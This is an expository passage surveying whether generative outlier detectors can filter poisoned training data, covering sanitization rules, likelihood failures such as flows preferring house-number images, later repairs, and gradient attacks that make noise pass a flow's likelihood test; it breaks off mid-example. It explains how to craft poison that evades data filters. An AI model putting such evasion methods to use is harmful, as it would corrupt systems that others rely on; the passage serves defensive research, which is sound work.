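# Can generative outlier detectors withstand poisoning attacks designed to pass them?

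## Filtering poisoned training data with outlier detectors

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves badly. A common defence is data sanitization, or removing suspicious examples before training. An outlier detector scores each example by how unusual it looks, and the defender discards those with the highest scores. The simplest detectors measure distances, such as how far an example lies from the average of its class. A generative detector scores examples using a model of the data distribution, such as a neural network that can produce realistic images or text, so it should distinguish real data from fake more finely. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, doubted that such a detector would withstand an attacker who designs the poison to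 pass it.

### Poisoning a spam filter

Spam filters are a natural target for poisoning because they learn from mail that strangers send. A well-known example is SpamBayes, which judges a message by its words. An attacker sends it spam filled with words from ordinary correspondence, and the attack can work even if nobody receives those messages. Once they enter the training set labeled as spam, the filter learns to associate the ordinary words with spam and begins to block legitimate mail. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of such attacks by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), attributes this one to Nelson and co-authors (2008). The attacker can take the words from the victim's mail, if they have seen some of it, or otherwise from a dictionary.

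Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training set alone and crafts an input that a trained model misclassifies. For example, researchers got abusive comments past Perspective, Google's toxic-language detector, by slightly altering the offensive words. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, treats evasion and poisoning as separate attacks. But when an outlier detector filters the training data, poisoning also requires evasion, because the detector is itself a model that the attacker has to evade.

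Poisoning attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack aims at chosen inputs, such as one person's pronunciation of one digit in a speech recognizer. An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the average test error, the share of ordinary new examples that the model gets wrong. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) likens this to a denial-of-service attack. Both that paper and the 2018 paper study indiscriminate attacks.

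They describe the contest as a game that starts with a clean training set of n examples. The attacker looks at this set and adds εn poisoned examples, where ε, the poisoned fraction, is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The defender then trains a model on the mixture without being told which points are poisoned. The attacker wants the model's test loss to be high, and the defender wants it to be low. With 10,000 clean emails and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 300 messages, and the defender trains on 10,300. The attacker may add points but not change existing ones, because a running service takes in new messages and reviews all the time, whereas editing stored data would first require a break-in.

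Under the rules, the attacker knows the clean data, the training algorithm and the details of the defence, and in the 2018 paper also sees the test set. No real spammer knows this much. Steinhardt and colleagues defend the assumption with the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule that a system's security should not depend on secrecy, and they add that determined attackers can often reverse-engineer what they need. A defence that survives an attacker who knows everything will also survive one who knows less, but the converse does not hold. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack, and a defence that has faced only non-adaptive attacks has not been tested much.

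### How sanitization works

Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of features, such as word counts, and y is the label. Sanitization takes four steps.

1. Fit the detector. From the training data the defender computes some parameters β, for example the average email of each class.
2. Score each point with a function s(x, y) that uses β and returns a larger number for a stranger point.
3. Set a threshold τ for each class. Koh and colleagues choose it so that the defender discards 5% of each class.
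4. Train on the rest in the usual way, by minimizing the average loss plus a penalty on large weights.

The feasible set, F = {(x, y) : s(x, y) < τ}, is the set of all points that the filter would accept, whether or not anyone has sent them. For a spam filter, these are all the messages that an attacker could get into the training set. The feasible set also excludes invalid inputs, such as messages in which a word appears a fractional or negative number of times.

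The defender assumes that poison must differ from clean data to change what the model learns, so removing whatever looks different removes the harmful part. The filter also discards some honest data, since it removes 5% whether or not anyone is attacking. Even so, a 3% attack can leave some poison behind. Suppose the 10,000 honest emails are split equally between spam and legitimate mail, and the attacker labels all 300 poisoned messages as spam. Removing 5% of the spam class then removes 265 messages, so even a detector that ranked every poisoned message as more unusual than every honest one would leave 35 in the training data.

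The five simple detectors in the 2018 paper differ only in how they score a point. Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the centroids (averages) of the two classes, and μ_y is the centroid of the class given by the point's label.

- **L2, or sphere:** the distance from the point to its class centroid, ‖x − μ_y‖. The feasible set for each class is a ball.
- **Slab:** the distance from the centroid along the line that joins the two centroids, |(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y)|. This keeps only the direction that separates the classes and ignores all others.
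- **Loss:** how badly a model fits the point after training on the full, unfiltered data.
- **SVD:** the part of x that sticks out of the few directions in which the data mostly vary. A singular value decomposition finds those directions; if the columns of V hold them, the score is ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖.
- **k-nearest-neighbour:** the distance from the point to its k-th closest neighbour in the training set, with k = 5.

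Some of these detectors depend on a few summary statistics and others on every point, which affects how easily an attacker can manipulate them. In the example above, 300 poisoned messages placed together would move the centroid of the spam class about 6% of the way towards themselves, so the ball would stay roughly where it was. The nearest-neighbour detector is far easier to manipulate. An attacker who sends six copies of the same absurd message gives each copy five neighbours at distance zero, and so the lowest possible score.

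Natural anomalies, such as corrupted files and mistyped labels, occur by accident and usually alone, and these outlier detectors are well suited to catching them. But a single attacker can choose each poisoned point with the others in mind, so that each looks normal among them.

The data used to fit the detector therefore matters. Steinhardt and colleagues separate fixed detectors from data-dependent ones. A fixed detector does not depend on the poison, because the defender either fits it on data the attacker cannot alter or writes it as a rule, such as a list of permitted words. The extreme case is an oracle, a detector based on the true distribution. No one can build an oracle, but it is useful for analysis, because if an attacker can beat it, there is reason to worry about every practical approximation. A data-dependent detector, like all five listed above, is fitted on the poisoned data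 set itself. This requires no trusted data, but it lets the attacker shift the filter as well as the model.

### The case for a better detector

At the start of 2018, there was good reason to think that filtering worked. The strongest known poisoning attacks were called "optimal" because they chose poisoned points to do the most damage to the learner. The attacker starts with a few mislabelled points, works out how the trained model's error would change if a point moved slightly, moves it in the direction that increases the error most, and repeats. The only restriction is that each feature stay within its permitted range. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* that, for a linear classifier, the loss on a poisoned point grows without limit as the point moves outward, so the attack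 keeps moving the point until it reaches the edge of its permitted range. In a toy problem with two features, the single poisoned point ended up on the boundary of the box they had drawn around the data, well away from the honest points of its class.

Points like that are easy to detect. On Spambase, a standard collection of emails, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 200 messages and fitted the detectors on another 200 that they assumed to be trustworthy. Without a filter, 20% poison raised the test error from 0.112 to 0.195. With any of three nearest-neighbour detectors, the error under the same attack stayed between 0.114 and 0.120. The attack did far more damage on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 1s from 7s. It raised the error from 0.037 to 0.391, and the best filter brought it back to about 0.07. The journal version of the sanitization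 paper, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021), also reports that common sanitization methods defeated every existing attack tested.

None of those attacks was adaptive, and Paudice and colleagues found evidence that harder-to-detect attacks can do more harm. They also tried random label flipping, in which the attacker gives honest examples the wrong label. This attack is weaker against an undefended learner, where 20% poison gave an error of 0.180 on Spambase. But flipped points lie closer to the honest points of their new class, and the filter only reduced the error to 0.149. With the same filter, the "optimal" attack did less harm, with an error of 0.116. They concluded that research on poisoning should account for detectability when designing attacks.

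A defender of generative detectors could accept all of this and blame the distance rules, which measure realism crudely. The L2 rule measures how far a message is from the average, not whether its words belong together, so a heap of unrelated words can pass. The slab rule is looser still, since an attacker can change a message as much as he likes in any direction the rule ignores. Steinhardt and colleagues found that IMDB film reviews were much easier to poison than images of digits, and they attributed this to the text's large number of features, many of them irrelevant, which leave the attacker room to get around the filter. A detector that accurately modelled real reviews might close off much of that room by removing points from the feasible set.

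In experiments by Paudice and colleagues, the only detector that estimated the local density of the data did best on Spambase, which has 54 features, and worst on MNIST, which has 784. They suspected that density is hard to estimate accurately in so many dimensions. Modern generative models are designed for such high-dimensional data, so it was reasonable to expect them to do better. Researchers are still pursuing this idea. *AutoDetect* (2025), for example, proposes a poison detector for military object-recognition systems that relies on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and reconstruct them.

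### Two reasons for doubt

The main result of the 2018 paper was that attacks built to pass the five simple detectors pass them and still do serious damage. Near the end, Koh and colleagues consider whether generative models would make better detectors and write that they are "skeptical of this approach".

**Premise 1. An attacker can do harm even if the defender has a perfect generative model.** Suppose the defender had the oracle, a model that matched the true distribution exactly, and accepted only points that were plausible under it. The attacker could still choose the most harmful plausible points and supply far more of them than would occur by chance. For example, some real newsletters read very much like advertising. Three hundred messages in that style, all labeled "spam", might shift the filter against newsletters in general, although none would look out of place on its own. For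 this premise the paper cites Steinhardt's thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), which studies when it is possible at all to learn from high-dimensional data that contain outliers. A textbook chapter, *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, explains that even for the simplest task, computing an average, one cannot identify the outliers individually in high dimensions, even when together they move the average a long way.

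**Premise 2. Attackers could probably exploit the flaws of a real generative model.** Neural networks are prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make the network misjudge them, and there are well-developed methods for making these. The premise is that such methods would fit into a min-max attack, in which the poisoner repeatedly searches the feasible set for the point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poison and updates the model. The search is fairly easy when the feasible set is a ball and harder when a deep network defines its boundary, but methods for making adversarial examples already search for inputs that a network wrongly accepts.

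The two premises are independent. The first, that even a perfect model leaves room for harm, is weak evidence against generative filtering without a figure for how much harm. A perfect model would be a good defence if it let an attacker add only one percentage point of error, but a poor one if it allowed twenty. The second premise is a forecast, and is only probable. The attacker needs points that both fool the detector and damage the learner, which is more than an ordinary adversarial example has to do, and few points may do both.

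## How generative models score a point as an outlier

To pass a generative detector, an attacker has to lower the outlier score it computes. The obvious choice of score is the negative log-likelihood, s(x) = −log p(x), where p is the model's probability density. The less probable an example is under the model, the higher its score. Some generative models compute p(x) exactly, while others only bound it or don't compute it at all. The amount of computation also matters, because the defender has to score every training example. Differentiability matters too, because the gradient of the score with respect to x shows an attacker how to change each feature to lower the score fastest.

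### Scores and their formulas

An autoregressive model predicts an example piece by piece, for instance each pixel from the pixels before it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write its log-likelihood as a sum over the D pieces:

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1})

A filter can score an image quickly because all the pixels are already known, so networks such as PixelCNN can compute every term in a single pass. Generating an image this way is slow because the model must produce the pixels one at a time.

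Language models have the same form, with words or fragments of words as the pieces. Their usual score is perplexity, exp(−(1/D) Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1})), which averages over the length of the text so that long messages do not score higher just for being long. Computing perplexity also takes one pass, but its gradient is less useful to an attacker. The gradient can suggest a direction, but words cannot be changed by small amounts, so the attacker has to try actual substitutions.

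A normalizing flow learns an invertible function f that turns data into simple noise, usually a standard Gaussian with density p_z. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact likelihood:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how probable the resulting noise is. The second corrects for how much f stretches the data. Where f spreads a small region of data over a large region of noise, the data in that region are denser. For an arbitrary function, the determinant would take a lot of computation, since a small colour image has 3,072 pixel values and the matrix has that many rows and columns. Flows avoid this with layers that copy half of the values and use them to compute how to scale and shift the other half. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explains that the log-determinant of such a layer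 is the sum of the log scaling factors. One pass therefore gives the exact score, and its gradient is exact too. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) used this gradient to raise and lower likelihoods at will.

An autoencoder compresses x into a short code z and decodes it again. The simplest score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the decoded version, on the theory that the network reconstructs well only what resembles its training data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) makes this probabilistic. Its encoder produces a distribution q(z|x) over codes, and the score is the negative of a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

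log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right measures how well the decoder recovers x, and the second measures how far the code is from the model's prior distribution of codes. Both scores are differentiable and need one pass through the encoder and one or more through the decoder. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) averaged over 16 sampled codes to tighten the bound. They also found that pixel-by-pixel error can be misleading. A VAE trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, reconstructed handwritten digits as barely recognizable shapes, yet the error was about the same as for clothing.

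A generative adversarial network (GAN) provides no density. It trains a generator against a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell real examples from generated ones, and a detector can use the discriminator's output D(x), the estimated probability that x is real. This takes one pass and is differentiable, but it measures the wrong thing. If the generator has density p_g, the ideal discriminator outputs

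D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + p_g(x)),

which compares the real data with the generator's fakes and carries little information about examples unlike either. With a perfect generator it would equal ½ everywhere. One discriminator that Choi and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST rated random noise as more real than clothing practically every time.

An energy-based model learns a function E(x) such that p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z is infeasible for images, but Z does not affect how points rank against each other, so the filter can use E(x) as the score. Computing E(x) takes one pass through the model, and its gradient is directly available.

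Diffusion models learn to remove noise. To score x, the defender mixes it with random noise ε, has the denoiser D guess the original, and measures the error:

s(x) = E_{t,ε} ‖D(α_t x + β_t ε, t) − x‖²

Here t sets the noise level, and α_t and β_t are the corresponding proportions of image and noise. The average covers many noise levels and random draws, so this family needs the most computation. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) timed six diffusion-based detectors on one graphics processor and got between 0.15 and 191 seconds per image. The slowest would take about 110 days to score a training set of 50,000 images one at a time. An attacker can differentiate these scores too, but each step of the search takes a similar amount of computation and gives a noisy gradient.

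Related models can also produce a likelihood, though this too takes extra computation. *MATCH* (2026) detects manufacturing defects with flow matching, which learns a smooth path between noise and data. Computing the full likelihood would be too slow for a production line, so the detector follows the path from x back to its noise x₀ and uses only −log p₀(x₀), which measures how improbable that noise is.

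### Scoring an example with its label

All of these formulas score x alone, but an attacker can poison the label y as well. A poison filter should therefore use −log p(x|y), which measures how unusual the input is among examples with the same label. Bayes' rule shows what this adds:

log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x) − log p(y)

A label-blind score keeps only log p(x) and drops log p(y|x), which measures how well the label fits the input. An unaltered image of a handwritten 1 therefore gets the same score whether it is labeled 1 or 7, so a label-blind filter cannot reject the mislabeled example and keep the correct one. Label-flipping attacks, which best survived the distance-based filters of Paudice and colleagues, consist of such mislabeled examples.

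A defender can train a separate model for each class, or one model that takes the label as an extra input, but a wrong label may still barely affect the score. Suppose an ideal classifier gives a genuine 1 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 7, and the two digits are equally common. The image scores about 20 bits higher with the wrong label than with the right one. But a flow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on handwritten digits averaged 1.262 bits for each of 784 pixels, or about 990 bits per image. If the scores of correctly labeled digits vary by much more than 20 bits, because of thick strokes or an odd slant, the wrong label will be hard to see in the total. The defender could isolate the label's effect by subtracting log p(x) from log p(x|y), but that difference doesn't measure whether the image itself is unusual, so a careful defender would check both the difference and the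 total.

The experiments below all score only the input x, so they measure how well generative models detect strange inputs but not how well the models detect wrong labels.

### Mistaking house numbers for typical data

Researchers usually test these scores on out-of-distribution detection. They train a model on one data set and check whether its scores separate that set from a second one. This should be much easier than catching poison, because nobody designed the images in the second set to evade detection.

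Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They scored each image by −log₂ p(x) divided by its number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits, compared with 3.464 for unseen CIFAR-10 images and 3.386 for the training images. Over 3,072 pixel values, the gap between unseen CIFAR-10 images and house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image. A filter that discarded the images with the highest scores would have removed the CIFAR-10 images and kept the house numbers.

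The same failure occurred with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and with other pairs of data sets. Glow trained on clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing (1.833 bits against 2.958, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood), and Glow trained on celebrity faces did the same for house numbers. The failure ran in only one direction. A flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits under the CIFAR-10 model.

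The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random outlier a higher score than a random ordinary example. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN images as the outliers, far worse than guessing.

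### Why likelihood fails

One explanation is that house numbers might occupy a region of high density but negligible volume, which would explain why the CIFAR-10 model never generates them despite giving them such high likelihoods. A standard Gaussian in a high dimension d has such a region. It is densest at its centre, but almost all of its samples lie at a distance of about √d from the centre, because there is so little volume near it. The region where the samples fall is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density even though no sample ever looks like it.

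However, typicality cannot be the whole explanation. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise that Glow maps images to should lie about 55.4 from the origin. Choi and colleagues found that CIFAR-10, SVHN and the celebrity faces all lay closer, at average distances between 42 and 54. Scoring images by how far they deviated from the expected distance gave an AUROC of 0.744 for SVHN but only 0.229 for the faces.

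A second account appeals to variance. Suppose two data sets have the same mean, and let Σ_p be the covariance of the training data and Σ_q that of the other set. To a second-order approximation, the other set's average log-likelihood exceeds that of the training data by

½ Tr[∇² log p · (Σ_q − Σ_p)],

where ∇² log p is the curvature of the log-density at the mean. If the density peaks there, the curvature is negative, and the data set with less variance gets the higher likelihood. SVHN has nearly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and less variance in all three colour channels. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that this approximation favours SVHN whatever values the model's parameters take. They could also raise an image's likelihood just by fading it towards grey.

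Serrà and colleagues attributed the problem to image complexity. When they simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose at every step. Across a dozen data sets, the size of an image after lossless compression had a correlation below −0.9 with its likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10, so an ordinary image compressor would have detected outliers about as well as the neural network.

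Ren and colleagues made a similar argument about background statistics. In a PixelCNN trained on clothing images, an image's likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black background pixels. They found the same problem in DNA, where a model trained on known bacteria separated them poorly from newly discovered ones, with an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on the share of its letters that were G or C.

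These accounts overlap a good deal. A photograph of a house number has low contrast and large smooth areas, so it compresses well and each pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reports that a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 predicts the pixels of house numbers more accurately than those of CIFAR-10 images. Summed over thousands of pixels, this advantage outweighs whatever the model has learned about animals and vehicles.

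If so, the failure should be less common where each feature carries meaning on its own. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that it is rare in tabular data. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE only on normal credit-card transactions, and it detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.991 for a classifier trained on known frauds. Word counts are more like tabular features than like the pixels of a photograph, so the SVHN result is weak evidence about a spam filter that uses them.

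### Repairs

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not help Nalisnick and colleagues. Choi and colleagues instead penalized disagreement between the models, using a quantity called the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

WAIC takes the mean and variance over the ensemble, and a low value marks an outlier. With five Glow models, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.075 to 1.00. This surprised the researchers, who had shown on a simple Gaussian that WAIC should not be able to recognize the typical set. Others have not matched the result. In the typicality paper, Nalisnick and colleagues built their own ensemble of five and found that house numbers still scored as well as CIFAR-10 or better. Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.221 with WAIC on clothing against digits. Using an ensemble also multiplies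 the training compute by the number of models.

Ren and colleagues proposed a likelihood ratio, which subtracts a second model's log-likelihood from the first's. The second model is trained on copies of the data with perhaps 10 to 20% of the pixels or letters replaced at random. This destroys the meaningful structure but leaves the background statistics largely intact, so the subtraction should cancel the background. The AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for the bacteria. They chose the corruption rate using other outliers, such as grey-scale versions of CIFAR-10, so a defender who does not know what the poison will look like might choose a worse rate.

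Serrà and colleagues replaced the second model with a compressor. Their score is S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the compressed size in bits and both terms are divided by the number of pixel values. The compressor needs no training and has no useful gradient, which might make an attack harder. With Glow, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs in a hundred classes, it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736, and with PixelCNN++ it barely changed (0.526 to 0.535). With Glow, new CIFAR-10 images also scored as slightly more unusual than the training images, with an AUROC of 0.618 where the ideal is 0.5. If a detector were fitted on the poisoned data set itself, the poison would likewise score as less unusual because the detector had trained on it.

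The typicality test, by Nalisnick and colleagues, treats an unusually high likelihood as suspicious too. It takes a batch of M examples and computes

| (1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H |,

where H is the average score on the training data. If the result exceeds a threshold set on held-out data, the test rejects the whole batch. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, with false alarms on about 1% of honest batches. Against CIFAR-100 it caught only about 20% of batches even at M = 150.

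But these batches consisted entirely of outliers, whereas poison is mixed with clean data. If an attacker added house-number images equal to 3% of the clean images in the CIFAR-10 training set, the average score would move by only about 0.03 bits per pixel value. That is less than the gap of 0.08 between CIFAR-10 images Glow had trained on and CIFAR-10 images it had not. To filter individual examples, the defender would have to test them one at a time (M = 1), where the test is weakest.

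### Accuracy in 2026

Most recent detectors use diffusion models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that switching to diffusion does not by itself stop the likelihood from depending strongly on image complexity. Denoising error does better, but it can also rank outliers as more normal than the training data. Javid and colleagues give a simple case in which the training data lie on two parallel sheets and the outliers lie halfway between them. Under heavy noise, even a perfect denoiser cannot determine which sheet a point came from, so its output is close to the midpoint between them. The outliers get the lowest error because they already lie there.

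Newer scores therefore also measure how the denoiser responds to its input. *EigenScore* (2025) estimates how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image, and in which directions. DUO combines denoising error with the sensitivity of the network's internal features to small changes in the noisy input. In the two-sheet example, the uncertainty between the sheets reveals the outliers that denoising error misses.

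Javid and colleagues compared old and new scores on all twelve pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the celebrity faces. The table gives AUROCs for three pairings and the average over all twelve. Each pairing lists the training data first.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.584 |
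| WAIC | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.502 | 0.698 |
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.538 | 0.701 |
| Denoising error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.897 |

So the original failure is largely solved. On larger images, DUO separated human faces from animal faces and microscope pictures almost perfectly, averaging 0.999. But it did only slightly better than guessing when telling celebrity faces from CIFAR-100 images (0.544), although it did the reverse perfectly.

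These averages also depend heavily on how the comparison is set up. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same diffusion model, trained on CIFAR-10, even when the data to protect were faces or house numbers. On a somewhat different set of twelve pairs, DDPM-OOD fell to about 0.55, probably because denoising error relies on a model trained on the data to protect, which a defender with an off-the-shelf model would not have. The best methods averaged between 0.89 and 0.92 with a single pass through the network. They record the network's internal features and measure how far each lies from its average on the clean data, relative to its usual spread. This is much like the L2 detector's distance rule, but applied to learned features instead of raw inputs.

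A filter with an AUROC of 0.897 can still miss many poisoned examples. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned examples follow bell curves of equal width, and the defender sets the threshold to discard 5% of the clean data. The filter would then catch about 56% of the poison, leaving about 130 of 300 poisoned examples in the training set. At an AUROC of 0.657, DUO's result for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it would catch about 14%. Poison that imitates the training data is more like this second case than like house numbers mixed in with animals.

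## Inputs crafted to fool a generative score

Nobody designed the house-number images to score as more normal than CIFAR-10 photographs, but anyone who can compute the score can deliberately cause errors in either direction. An outlier attack changes an outlier until the detector accepts it as normal, and an inlier attack changes a normal example until the detector rejects it, usually too slightly for a person to notice.

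A poisoner needs the outlier attack, because a poisoned point has to pass the filter as well as do damage. An inlier attack could get good data discarded, but it requires altering legitimate examples, which a poisoner who can only add points can't do. The inlier attack is a bigger threat to detectors that screen a finished system's inputs, such as medical scans.

### Following the gradient

Pope and colleagues took the standard attack on classifiers, projected gradient descent (PGD), and applied it to the log-likelihood. For an outlier attack, each step is

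x_{t+1} = Proj(x_t + α · sign(∇ log p(x_t)))

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the image more probable. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same small amount α. An inlier attack uses a minus instead of the plus. Proj then pulls back any value that has moved more than r, the strength of the attack, from where it started. At strength 8, no value moves more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 3% of the range.

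This limit keeps the altered image looking like the original. A poisoner usually has no original to preserve and can use anything in the feasible set, so in this respect an attack at strength 8 is weaker than what a poisoner could try. But the poisoner's points must also harm the learner, a requirement most attacks in this literature ignore.

### Why narrow directions dominate the score

If the function f in a normalizing flow is linear, the model is just a Gaussian, and Pope and colleagues could work out the best inlier attack exactly. Let λ_i be the variance of the data along direction i, and d_i the distance of a point from the mean along that direction. Then

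log p(x) = constant − ½ Σ_i d_i² / λ_i

Moving a point 0.1 from the mean along a direction with variance 0.0001 lowers its log-likelihood by 0.1² / (2 × 0.0001) = 50 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), making it about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable. The same move along a direction with variance 1 lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats. The best inlier attack from the mean therefore puts the whole step into the direction with the smallest variance. Pope and colleagues showed that the same perturbation is also the best one to add to every example at once. Here it would lower the average log-likelihood by the same 50 nats.

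In photographs, the narrow directions mostly correspond to fine detail. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a faint pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next is very improbable, even though a person would hardly notice it.

An outlier attack can exploit the same formula. A typical sample lies about one standard deviation from the mean in each direction, which lowers its log-likelihood by half a nat per direction on average. If 100 directions each have variance 0.0001, they lower it by about 50 nats in total. An attacker can recover those 50 nats by setting the 100 deviations to zero, which moves the point by only about 0.1. Moving the point ten standard deviations along a direction with variance 1 then lowers the log-likelihood by 10²/2 = 50 nats. The result has the same likelihood as a typical sample, so even a test that also rejects unusually high likelihoods would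 accept it. A detector that checked each direction separately would catch it, but the likelihood combines all the directions into one score.

### Attacks on normalizing flows

Deep flows were just as sensitive. Pope and colleagues attacked Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the average score on test images in bits per pixel value. The table gives their results for inlier attacks on models with ordinary training, adversarial training (only attacked images), and hybrid training (equal numbers of clean and attacked images).

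| Training | No attack | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2.0 million |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

A few extreme images probably account for much of the two million. The score for one picture of a frog rose from 1.6 to only 150 at the same strength. The effect was smaller on other data but still large. With a Glow model trained on photographs of bedrooms, the score rose from 2.4 to 27.0 at strength 8. With RealNVP, an older flow, the score on celebrity faces rose from 2.9 to 24.9 after 50 steps, while random noise of the same strength raised it only to 5.8.

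The outlier attack started from images of pure random noise. At strength 8, the altered images scored about as well as real photographs. One scored 4.2, compared with an average of 3.4 for real test images. It still looked like noise, because no pixel value had moved by more than 3% of its range. This result matters most for poisoning, but the paper shows only example images and gives no average score for the altered noise.

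In the table, hybrid training looks like a good defence against inlier attacks, since it limits the damage at strength 8 and worsens results on clean images by only 0.2 bits. But the figures cover only those attacks, so they don't show whether a hybrid model would reject the altered noise. It might do worse, because hybrid training makes the model assign high probability to slightly corrupted photographs, which could enlarge the feasible set.

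A steadier score also doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong decisions. Pope and colleagues analysed adversarial training for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and found that each round leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by a constant. Every score then changes less under attack. However, a filter that discards the 5% of points with the highest scores uses only their ranking, which stays the same when all the squared distances are divided by the same number, so it would accept exactly the same points as before. The hybrid Glow model has a related problem. Attacked photographs still average 5.9, against 3.6 for clean ones, so a threshold set on clean photographs would probably still reject most of the attacked ones.

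### Changing what an autoencoder reconstructs

In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked variational autoencoders and a hybrid of the autoencoder and the GAN. They imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other compressed codes instead of images. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten that the receiver's decoder turns into something else, such as a request for money.

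Their most effective method attacks the code. The attacker picks a target image with code z_t and searches for an input x* that stays close to the original x while its code moves close to z_t:

minimize λ‖x − x*‖ + ‖z_t − encoder(x*)‖

On photographs of house numbers, with a 0 as the target, the decoder reconstructed about 85 of 100 attacked images as convincing zeros. A variant that worked on the decoded image instead of the code produced about 5. Random noise of the same size barely changed the reconstructions of handwritten digits, so the attack depends on the choice of perturbation, not just its size.

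The effect on an outlier detector depends on which part of the autoencoder the score uses. If the autoencoder reconstructs a 7 as a 0, the reconstruction error is large and a filter based on that error would reject the image, which makes the method an inlier attack. But the image's code looks like that of an ordinary 0, so a filter that checked only whether the code was typical would accept it. To pass a filter based on reconstruction error, a poisoner would need an outlier that the network reproduces faithfully. Kos and colleagues did not look for one, but it may not be hard to find. Even without an attack, the clothing autoencoder of Choi and colleagues reproduced digits with about the same error as clothing.

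### Models that take the label into account

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) proved by counterexample that a nearly perfect conditional model p(x|y) is not guaranteed to detect adversarial inputs.

Suppose the data have 100 dimensions. Class 0 lies inside a ball of radius 1.1, with 99% of its points in the shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1 and the other 1% in the inner ball of radius 1. Class 1 lies almost entirely in a distant shell, but 0.1% of its points also fall in the inner ball. The model describes class 1 exactly but wrongly spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1.

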